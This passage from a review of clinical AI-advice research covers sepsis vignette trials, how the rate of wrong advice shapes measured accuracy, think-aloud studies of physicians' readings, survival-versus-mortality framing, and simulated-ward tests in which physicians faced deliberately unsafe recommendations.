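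The tool divides treatment into 12 plans, combining four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors. It finds 100 past patients who resemble the current one, groups them by the plan they received and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. A plan can look good because doctors gave it to patients who were already improving. The researchers matched patients on how ill they were, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

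The researchers first tested the tool on the records of 6,928 patients that were not used to train it. They gave more weight to patients whose doctors had happened to do what the tool would have recommended. By this estimate, following the tool was associated with better outcomes than the doctors' own decisions. They then defined complex patients in four ways. In three of these four groups, the estimate favored the doctors but was too imprecise to show that the tool was worse. They built the experiment around complex patients because doctors already have clear guidelines for simple cases, so advice changes little there.

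The six vignettes described real patients under made-up names. One patient, "Deborah Walker," was a 64-year-old with pneumonia on a ventilator, whose blood pressure had dropped to 80/45 although she was already receiving a vasopressor. For each patient, physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. These included conditional plans that the tool could not recommend, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work.

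Five critical care experts had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted an option as optimal if no other option for that patient was rated higher. Between one and four options per patient met this standard.

The 228 US critical care physicians each decided four to six cases. Chance assigned each physician to one format of advice and also picked one case on which that physician saw no advice, which supplied the unaided baseline. The researchers then estimated how physicians would have done if they had always followed what they saw:

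| Format of advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor. A single recommended plan is either optimal or not, so the 31.8% figure means the advice was optimal in about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw it did much better than that, but a physician who ignored it completely could also expect to score higher than the tool, at 47.1%.

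None of the three formats differed significantly from that baseline. The single recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.077. (The 95% interval, 1.10 to 2.58, excludes 1 because, unlike the p-value, it isn't corrected for comparing several groups.) The analysis planned before data collection used the full seven-point ratings and gave an odds ratio of only 1.22, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.67. The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the options-to-avoid format in both analyses, though the planned one only narrowly reached significance.

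### Plans next to the recommended one

Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to know how physicians who received mostly poor advice avoided doing worse. They laid the plans out on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan adjacent if it differed from the AI's by one step in one direction. In this invented example, the AI recommends up to a liter of fluid and no vasopressor:

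| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 liter | More than 1 liter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | | Adjacent | AI's plan | Adjacent |
| One vasopressor | | Doctor's original plan | Doctor's final plan (adjacent) | |
| Several vasopressors | | | | |

A doctor might intend to start a vasopressor without giving fluid, then add fluid after reading the AI's advice but keep their own vasopressor plan. A researcher who records only whether the doctor followed the AI's whole plan will write "no" both before and after, and conclude that the advice had no effect. In the experiment, physicians often accepted the fluid part of the advice and changed the vasopressor part, as the same group had also observed in earlier interviews.

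With a single recommendation, physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided. They chose an adjacent plan in 33.2%, almost the same as the 33.3% without advice. This overall figure combines a fall from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and a rise from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes was.

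Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They argue that a conflicting recommendation led physicians to reconsider the patient, and that the physicians then turned poor advice into a better plan. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when a tool is useful. A yes-or-no measure, for example, would miss adaptation because it would count every adjacent plan as a rejection.

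However, the figures could arise even if physicians didn't recognize poor advice. The experiment found that the share of plans adjacent to the recommended one fell when the advice was good and rose when it was poor. The same would happen if every physician moved one step toward the recommendation, whatever its quality. When the advice is good, many unaided physicians already choose an adjacent plan, so one step takes them to the recommended plan. When the advice is poor, most unaided physicians choose a plan farther away, so one step takes them to an adjacent plan.

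Whether moving partway toward the tool's recommendation helps depends on where the best plan is. In the poor-advice cases, the odds of being optimal were about 48 times as high for plans adjacent to the recommended one as for plans farther away. The tool was therefore mostly wrong by a single step, and moving partway toward its advice was a good idea. If its recommendations had been badly wrong, moving toward them could have led physicians away from the best plan.

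Some physicians' comments suggest that the advice made them reconsider. Seven wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to say that it had made them second-guess their plan. But the experiment did not record physicians' plans before they saw the advice, so it could not show whether any individual changed a plan. The researchers also added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data. A follow-up could ask for a plan before showing the advice, and include cases in which the tool is wrong by a wide margin.

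The list of options to consider came closer than the other formats to AI output that contradicts itself, because its two or three plans could be very different. Physicians chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% when unaided, and this increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. Six participants, five of them in this group, disliked such lists. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The researchers had expected less directive advice to protect physicians from bad recommendations, but the results did not support this.

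### How often the advice is wrong

The sepsis tool made its errors itself, although the researchers chose the kind of patient on which it made them. In most experiments, the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues made it wrong in two of eight cases, and both trials that planted errors in a language model's advice made it wrong in three of six. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) included wrong advice in 11 of 21.

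This choice can determine whether the AI appears to help. If *e* is the share of wrong advice, clinicians' overall accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with correct advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

In the invented example from the start of this section, doctors got 75% of cases right alone, 85% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The same doctors, reacting in the same way to each piece of advice, would produce these results:

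| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with AI | Compared with 75% alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 8 points better |
| 25% | 75% | No difference |
| 50% | 65% | 10 points worse |

The tool stops helping when its error rate *e* reaches (85 − 75) / (85 − 45) = 25%. An experiment with 50% wrong advice would therefore hide the benefit of a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice, so that a hospital can calculate the benefit using its own tool's error rate.

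That correction assumes that doctors react to a wrong recommendation in the same way whether errors are common or rare, which may not be true. Doctors who have just seen several mistakes have reason to check the next recommendation, but they may stop checking after the tool has been right for months. In that case, they would be even less accurate with wrong advice on the ward than in the experiment, though they would see it less often. This matters more as tools improve, because their errors become rarer and an experiment with 50% wrong advice becomes less like practice.

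Dratsch and colleagues tried to build radiologists' confidence in the AI before showing any errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy would be about 62%. With 5% wrong, it would be about 77%.

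Choudhury and colleagues measured how clinicians' trust changed as errors accumulated. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points for accepting or rejecting its advice. Over the 21 cases, trust declined in one series of vignettes but not in the other. The two series contained different cases, and one had a 45-second time limit, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference.

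Before learning which recommendations were wrong, participants rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

### Time, experts and the cases themselves

In the sepsis experiment, physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and half of them took between 73 and 159 seconds. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) recorded medians of 519 seconds in one group and 565 in the other, but physicians in that trial had to work out a diagnosis, while those in the sepsis experiment chose a plan from a list. Still, speed could have affected which format did best. Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation worked because it was simple, and simplicity probably matters most to physicians who spend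 less than two minutes on a patient. With more time, they might have made better use of several options.

The five sepsis experts, like the academic physicians in Kano, worked from written information alone. Sivaraman and colleagues could have used the actual patients' outcomes instead, but survival is hard to attribute to one decision in a long stay in intensive care. For 28 of the 88 options, the experts' ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale, and they had to settle the score by discussion.

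The vignettes included some examination findings, such as crackling sounds in the lungs, but neither the experts nor the participants could examine a patient. Twenty-two participants wrote that further details, such as bedside assessments of how much fluid the patient was carrying, would help them decide. That information might change which plan is best, and so which advice counts as wrong.

Choudhury and colleagues used cases further removed from real patients. GPT-4 drafted the vignettes, the correct diagnoses and the wrong alternatives from a 2010 medical textbook. One physician checked the material and found no diagnosis that needed correcting. A model that starts from a textbook is likely to write patients whose symptoms fit the disease. This should make wrong advice easier to spot than it would be with real patients, but participants still accepted half of it.

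However, 59 of the 68 participants were registered nurses, who do not ordinarily make all these diagnoses themselves. The researchers recruited participants through a commercial survey panel and did not verify their credentials. In the series with the time limit, they counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which especially affects the figures for underreliance. Participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations if the missing answers count, and 13.2% if they don't. Choudhury and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and say that it doesn't establish any effect on real care.

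### Volunteers, and the case for testing on paper

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but it doesn't make them typical of clinicians in general. The sepsis study drew on lists of 1,691 physicians, of whom 247 (about 15%) took part. Three-quarters of the final sample worked at university-affiliated institutions, and all were willing to take part in a study about AI for $75. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* surveyed US family and internal medicine physicians in 2023 and early 2024, and its 420 participants came from a sample of 10,000.

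Its results suggest that who volunteers could matter. Physicians with prior exposure to AI agreed more strongly that the tool had contributed to their decision and had improved the care they could give. If these physicians are also more likely to volunteer, experiments will tend to overstate AI's influence on the average doctor. The researchers could not assign prior exposure at random, and the physicians were describing their own behavior, so the association is not proof.

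The survey used an unusual design, the sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial (SMART). Each physician read a short scenario in stages rather than one complete vignette, and the researchers randomized a different feature at each stage. The patient was a 33-year-old woman who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Physicians read a five- or ten-sentence description of an invented tool called MedAssist, and the longer version also covered the tool's accuracy and the data its developers had used. The tool then either recommended treatment or did not.

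Neither the type of decision nor the amount of information significantly affected the main outcomes, which were physicians' confidence in the decision and how much they thought the tool improved care. In further analyses, physicians deciding about the antidepressant trusted the tool's consistency a little less than those deciding about the referral, and relied more on their own examination. But the survey had no reference standard, so it can't show whether they were right to do so. It also didn't record physicians' initial decisions to compare with the recommendation.

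The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe real care, but they argue that vignettes belong in safety assessment before deployment because developers in high-stakes fields should understand how people will use a system before anyone depends on it. This is a good reason to run experiments with wrong advice. If many physicians accept a dangerous recommendation in a vignette, a hospital can change the display or the training before the tool affects a patient. Reassuring results deserve less confidence, particularly if participants were watching for errors because the advice was often wrong.

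Their own survey is a weak example of such an assessment because it mainly measured attitudes. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists thought less of advice labeled as AI but followed it just as often, and in Choudhury's pilot, clinicians accepted many recommendations that they trusted less. A safety test therefore has to record and score decisions. The researchers say the logical next step is to study physicians using AI in working clinics and link their decisions to patient outcomes.

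## Interview and think-aloud studies of how clinicians read the same output

Experiments that count clinicians' choices show little about how they interpreted the AI's output. Heart-pump specialists drew opposite conclusions from the same survival chart, and counting their decisions would not have explained why. To find out, researchers ask clinicians to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while they work through a case with the tool on the screen.

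*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis treatment, followed a typical procedure. The researchers told physicians to imagine they were preparing for morning rounds and to explain their thinking as if a trainee were shadowing them. When a physician fell silent, the researchers asked, "What are you thinking right now?" In the transcripts, they marked each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, along with any AI output that had clearly influenced it. At least two researchers coded each transcript and resolved disagreements by discussion. They then sorted the 544 codes into groups to look for patterns.

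Interview and think-aloud studies can miss some of the AI's influence, because a doctor can adopt a suggestion without noticing and so never mention it. People who know they are being observed may also reason more tidily than usual.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US academic hospital system. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The study used a replica of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model for sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, and recommends the fluid and vasopressor doses associated with the fewest deaths in each group in its data.

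The four cases came from real hospital records, with made-up names and a short vignette that added only general background. The researchers chose moments when the model recommended something different from what doctors most often did for such patients. Each clinician decided one case without AI. For the next they saw a recommendation in words, then one with a chart of the patient features behind it, and finally one with a ranked list of five treatments. In each case they chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain fluids and vasopressors.

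Their decisions matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it, and 33% of the time (eight decisions out of 24) when they didn't. From the transcripts, the researchers identified four patterns in how people used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did in their three cases with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let the advice affect a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others |
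| Consider | 3 | Either adopted the advice or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Negotiating could mean accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or accepting both but not at the same time. One physician didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work. The same group later measured this kind of partial acceptance in its randomized sepsis experiment.

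Clinicians also disagreed about how useful the exact doses were. One physician, who already agreed with the tool's general plan, was glad to leave the amount of fluid to it. Another saw a recommendation of 75 milliliters over four hours and compared it to "sprinkling water on her." The model could recommend only five levels of fluid, which the researchers had set so that each covered a similar number of past four-hour periods. Patients received little fluid in most of those periods, so the levels were low.

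The four patterns should not be treated as types of clinician. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the AI did not influence 45 of the 72 decisions that clinicians made with it. If every clinician had the same 62.5% chance of disregarding the advice in each case, about six of the 24 would disregard it all three times (0.625³ = 24%), and about one would never disregard it (0.375³ = 5%). In the study, seven always disregarded it and two never did. Seniority didn't explain the differences between clinicians either, since both of those who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians.

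The label "ignoring" is also slightly misleading. One physician in that group kept to the original plan but said the recommendation had probably "made me think more about starting vasopressors." A vignette study that recorded only the decision would not have captured this. It would also have missed the effect of the explanatory charts, which led clinicians to rate the tool as more useful and the cases as harder but did not clearly change how often they agreed with the tool.

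### Opposite uses of the same information

In the 2026 study, researchers followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds in four hospitals, then held think-aloud sessions with 25 fellows, physicians who have finished general training and are specializing. Each fellow decided four complex cases built from real records, three of them with AI output. The software found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and displayed different facts about them on seven alternative screens. The researchers call these facts reasoning cues. The eight cues included unusual features of the case, a risk score, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan.

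The researchers coded individual thoughts instead of sorting people into groups, and described 11 ways a cue could affect a thought. Cues often had effects that a designer would not expect. For one patient, the screen flagged a history of heart-valve disease, normally a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided the old problem had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows who decided the case without AI gave her more than a liter.

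Clinicians also drew different conclusions from what other doctors had done. One fellow had planned to give a diuretic, saw that "pretty much nobody did that," and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. Another fellow saw what most doctors had done and took it as a sign that they had intervened when they should have waited.

Some fellows were influenced without saying so. Every AI screen for a patient named Richard Sullivan mentioned diuretics in some way. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw one considered a diuretic, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Those who saw the AI gave differing accounts of how it had affected them. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

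### One estimate, two decisions

*How do physicians decide to treat*, a vignette study, starts from the premise that the choice to treat depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. The heart-pump chart showed survival with a pump but not without one, so doctors had to estimate survival without one themselves. Doctors who agree on that estimate can still reach opposite decisions if the team could also operate later.

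Suppose a tool estimates that a patient with heart failure has a 40% chance of being alive in a year with a pump implanted now. If the chance without a pump is 10%, that is a strong argument for operating. But perhaps the team could first treat the patient's failing kidneys and operate in three weeks, which would give a 55% chance. The 40% then becomes an argument against operating now. In these invented figures, two doctors accept the same estimate for an implant now and the same estimate for no implant:

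| Doctor's view | Implant now | Never implant | Stabilize, then implant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient may well die waiting | 40% | 10% | 35% | Operate now |
| The patient can probably wait | 40% | 10% | 55% | Wait |

The doctors disagree about how likely the patient is to survive the wait. Suppose both believe that a patient who gets through those three weeks and then receives the pump has a 70% chance of being alive at the end of the year. The chance of survival with waiting is then:

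chance with waiting = chance of surviving the wait × 70%

The first doctor puts the chance of surviving the wait at 50%, which gives 35%. The second puts it at 79%, which gives about 55%. Waiting is better if the chance of surviving the wait is above 40 / 70, or about 57%. A doctor would normally judge that chance by examining the patient, but a vignette reader has to guess.

Neither doctor has misread the tool. A researcher would learn more by asking each of them to estimate survival with every option than by recording only the decision.

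### What the percentage refers to

Doctors can also disagree about what the 40% means for their patient. It may mean that 40 of 100 similar past patients survived. Even if those patients were a good match, a sample of 100 leaves a margin of roughly 30% to 50%. The larger problem for some clinicians was that their patient might not resemble the group. One participant in the 2023 study said that differences between patients made it "fraught" to use population estimates in an individual's care. A doctor who thinks the patient is stronger than the group's average will consider 40% too low, and one who thinks the patient is unusually frail will consider it too high.

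An estimate also depends on the care earlier patients received. In the 2026 study, one screen showed the patient's risk of being on vasopressors 12 hours later, as a rough measure of how ill the patient would become. One fellow saw that a patient was unlikely to need vasopressors and felt more confident about trying fluids first. But some of the similar earlier patients may have avoided vasopressors because their doctors gave them fluids. A doctor who gave no treatment because of the same low risk could make the prediction wrong.

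Past care also differs from present care. The records in both sepsis studies came from one US hospital, and those in the 2026 study dated from 2008 to 2019. A surgeon whose results have improved since a model's data were collected could reasonably expect to do better than the model estimates, though surgeons might also expect this without good reason.

Some clinicians treat the facts behind a prediction as reasons for a treatment. In the 2023 study, the feature chart listed the five measurements that did most to place the patient in one of the 750 groups. The chart was accurate about the grouping, but it did not explain why the model recommended a certain drug for that group. One physician, looking at a low blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test), asked why it would lead to "starting fluids and not vasopressors," and rejected the advice partly because no answer was apparent.

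### Survival or mortality

A 90% chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10% chance of dying from it, but people respond to the two descriptions differently. In the classic experiment, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. According to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, the data showed that surgery had a clear advantage over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk.

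All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures described the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, presumably because people then drew on what they already believed about surgery and radiation. The physicians chose as if they were the patients, so the experiment doesn't directly show how they would treat someone else.

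A review of later studies, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when the figures described survival. The effect persisted but was less convincing in studies that were better designed or examined actual decisions, so hypothetical cases may exaggerate the effect. *Numbers do not add up* describes the lung-cancer pattern as the reverse of the usual framing effect and looks for the cause in how researchers word the problem. If the wording of the whole question matters that much, a hospital would have to test its own display because it can't assume that a survival chart will make its doctors operate more often.

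Some evidence from real patients suggests that wording affects doctors' predictions less than families'. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, researchers asked for the chance that critically ill patients would survive their hospital stay, or the chance that they would die. Senior intensive-care physicians scored 0.85 with the first question and 0.79 with the second, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The people making decisions on the patients' behalf scored 0.69 and 0.56, the latter no better than guessing. However, this score depends only on whether a person ranks patients in the right order, so it would not change if being asked about death made every doctor ten percentage points more pessimistic.

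In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested different formats for AI survival estimates. Fifty-one US oncologists read about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each would live, and then saw an AI estimate. Some AI estimates were in months, such as "18 to 24 months." Others only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, using phrases such as "a poor prognosis," and some did both.

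| AI estimate | Oncologists' estimates counted as accurate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9% |
| Relative to the doctor's other patients | 56.8% |
| In months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because Parikh and colleagues centered the AI's ranges on the same figures they used to judge accuracy. They counted an answer as accurate if it was within a third of a published index, which they had adjusted after discussion with specialists, so an oncologist who copied the AI's months would be counted as accurate. The results do show that readers could not turn a relative statement into months, which is unsurprising because doctors see different mixes of patients.

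Better estimates hardly affected decisions. Oncologists' rates of recommending palliative care or a conversation about the patient's wishes for future care changed by about one percentage point. Guidelines recommend both for all three patients, and the oncologists had already recommended them more often than doctors do in practice, so there was little room for improvement in the worst cases. But in the case with the best prognosis, only 43.1% had recommended palliative care, and the AI's estimate didn't change that either. The estimate may only have confirmed what those oncologists already thought, that the patient was doing fairly well.

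### Separating the vignette from the output

Invented patients are probably not the only reason clinicians read AI output in opposite ways. The two sepsis studies took their cases from real records and used working models, and clinicians still drew different conclusions from similar output.

Part of the disagreement probably came from deciding from written cases. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study mentioned that they would next gather information at the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, "what I would do is walk into the room" and examine the patient with a leg-raise test and ultrasound. Two doctors who disagreed about a chart might agree after the same test. When fellows in the 2026 study wanted more information, the protocol required the researchers to ask what they would recommend without it. This produced an answer for every case, but the fellows would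 have postponed some of those decisions on a ward.

Researchers could show the same clinicians the same case twice, several weeks apart, to learn whether they disagree because they hold different assumptions or because they read inconsistently. If half of them read a chart as a reason to operate and half as a reason to wait, two clinicians picked at random would disagree about half the time. If clinicians also disagreed with their own earlier reading nearly half the time, the split would mostly reflect inconsistency. If they changed their minds in only 5% of cases, they would be bringing stable assumptions to the chart, and researchers could ask what those were.

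Another test would give half the clinicians the 40% alone and the other half all three survival estimates. If the split shrank in the second group, the original output had left out something that readers needed. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, criticized earlier studies of risk formats for a similar omission. Physicians expect more of a treatment when told that it cuts risk by a third than when told that it cuts risk by two percentage points, but those studies had not given them the starting risk.

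The 2026 study came close to this test. On some screens, fellows could select a treatment and see the risk among similar patients who had received it. One fellow compared doing nothing with giving a diuretic and chose the diuretic because its predicted outcome was better. When the screen showed no meaningful difference between treatments, some fellows felt free to follow their usual practice, so doctors can have a good reason to choose differently even after seeing the comparison. The study recorded only five or six decisions per case on each screen, too few to show whether the comparison reduced disagreement overall.

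Comparing outcomes under different treatments is useful only if the patients were similarly ill. One screen showed the best outcomes among patients whose doctors had stopped both fluids and vasopressors, probably because doctors stop treatment in patients who are recovering. The fellow who saw this was surprised, guessed that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure, and gave some fluid anyway. A less careful clinician could have taken the comparison as a reason to stop treatment in a patient who needed it.

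The most direct test would use a real patient. Several clinicians who had examined the patient would write down what the chart implied before discussing it, while others would do the same from the written record. If the first group agreed among themselves and the second did not, the likely cause would be bedside information missing from the record. If both groups disagreed among themselves, adding detail to the vignette wouldn't help, and the designers would need to change the output. A hospital that would not let a chart influence live care could run this test after the team had chosen a treatment, though people might then read the chart to fit their decision.

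### What samples of 24 or 25 can support

Think-aloud studies are good at showing that some clinicians read an output in a particular way, but a small study can easily miss a rare misreading. If 10% of clinicians read a chart in a certain way, a sample of 24 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of including at least one of them. If only 2% misread it, the sample has about a 62% chance of including none of them. A hospital could therefore find no dangerous misreading in 24 sessions even if one in 50 of its doctors would make one.

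The studies don't show how common each reading is. Seven of 24 clinicians (29%) ignored the advice, but even for a random sample the plausible range would be about 15% to 49%. These samples were not random. The 2023 participants worked in one academic hospital system, the 2026 participants were fellows, and the researchers picked cases that were unusually complex or where the AI departed from usual care. Ordinary cases would produce fewer conflicts, and perhaps fewer ways of handling them.

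Small samples also can't show whether a reading helped the patient. The fellows who gave more fluid after checking the flagged heart condition had reasoned carefully, which counts in the cue's favor, but a transcript doesn't show whether the extra fluid was right for her.

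## Simulated wards and other tests short of live care

Researchers can test clinicians in conditions closer to bedside care than written cases without putting a patient at risk. A simulated ward adds a room, a monitor, a nurse and a body to examine, and an actor can play a patient who asks questions and has wishes. Clinicians can also judge their own current patients while someone else decides the treatment, which reproduces almost everything about live care except the consequences of their judgments. A hospital can run the tool in silent mode, on real patients but without showing its output to the people treating them.

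### Sepsis treatment on a mannequin

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse, giving scripted answers. The physician chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor and said whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

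The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each physician received six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. One unsafe recommendation, for example, sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it on new patients, and revealed afterwards that it did not exist.

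All the physicians chose doses for every mannequin, whereas heart-pump specialists had said they couldn't decide about invented patients. The type of decision probably explains much of the difference. Intensive-care physicians adjust these drugs constantly and can correct a bad dose within hours, but a surgeon cannot easily undo an implant.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 152 | 76 |
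| Physician would stop the doses | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (milliliters per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's summary compares 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected with 29% of safe ones. These figures aren't comparable, because the 92% includes cases in which the physician let the doses through but asked for a second opinion, and the 29% does not. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague would probably have caught the error. But physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests had nothing to do with the AI. The percentages imply that physicians failed to stop 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven of them. They asked for help with unsafe advice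 in general at roughly the same rate, so there is no sign that physicians who missed the danger were especially likely to seek help.

The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped could matter more on a ward, where unsafe advice should be much rarer than in the experiment. If a tool gave 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, physicians would stop eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones at the rates in the simulation. Some of those 287 decisions would be reasonable, since "safe" advice in the study only had to avoid extremes, not be the best treatment. Physicians may also be quicker to stop a machine that gives drugs by itself than to reject a suggestion on a screen.

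Physicians' own prescriptions are less reassuring than their answers about stopping the machine. After unsafe advice, they changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08, though a few people who accepted an extreme dose could account for much of that change. By comparison, the physicians whose eye movements the researchers could track differed from the group's average dose by about 0.04 before seeing any advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician could refuse to let a machine give a dose and still be influenced by it.

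In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the doses. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation. With so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 18%. Nurses at the heart-pump hospitals had hoped that a prediction would help them challenge a senior doctor. This result is only weak evidence against that idea, because the nurse in the simulation was a stranger arguing for a dangerous dose.

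### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Senior doctors made up 55% of the whole group but 32% of those 19, so the eye-tracking results mostly describe junior doctors.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, report an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after unsafe advice. The researchers take this to mean that physicians did not investigate why the advice might be wrong. But an extreme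 dose can be obviously wrong from the number alone, and a physician who had just examined the patient may have seen no need to check again. Physicians might have gone back to the chart if the error had been subtler.

Explanations are supposed to help at this point by showing the user where the AI went wrong. The four explanations on the screen showed the estimated advantage of the recommended dose over others, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most influential measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

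The study was also a poor test of whether explanations can expose an error, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The results do cast doubt on physicians' own reports of how useful explanations are. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

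Nagendran and colleagues also used the eye tracking to compare how long physicians looked at each object with what chance would predict from its size in their view. Physicians looked at the vital-signs monitor 12.5 times as much as chance would predict and at the AI screen 6.5 times as much. The ratio for the mannequin was 1.3, which was not significantly different from chance. A mannequin doesn't turn gray or struggle to answer a question, so there was probably little to see. The simulation therefore restored less of the bedside information missing from written cases than the room's appearance would suggest.

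Unlike on a ward, physicians in the study had no time pressure, made one decision per patient and could not see how the patient responded. They also had to prescribe exact hourly doses, although they normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drugs. The researchers asked for doses because AI tools of this kind recommend them.

### Actors as patients

A patient's opinions can complicate a disagreement between a clinician and an AI tool. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the UK's Shared CAIRE project, in which 21 clinicians held mock consultations with actors. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a cesarean.

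The researchers compared six arrangements. One had no AI. In three others, the AI gave the clinician a recommendation, relevant information such as risk figures, or both. In the fifth, the AI talked to the patient and agreed on a decision, and the clinician could either approve it or call the patient in and replace it. In the sixth, the AI talked to the patient first, then passed the conversation and its recommendation to the clinician, who also saw the patient. The AI's output was scripted. In each specialty, it agreed with clinical guidance in one case, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified a third in which the right answer was unclear.

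Clinicians often found disagreeing with the AI unpleasant. In one obstetric case, the patient had a vertical scar from an earlier cesarean, which normally rules out a vaginal birth, but the AI recommended one. An obstetrician said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." Another clinician still disagreed with the AI but felt guilty for perhaps not knowing the subject well enough. Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation, and Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to use only tools of that kind until the UK reforms its product liability law.

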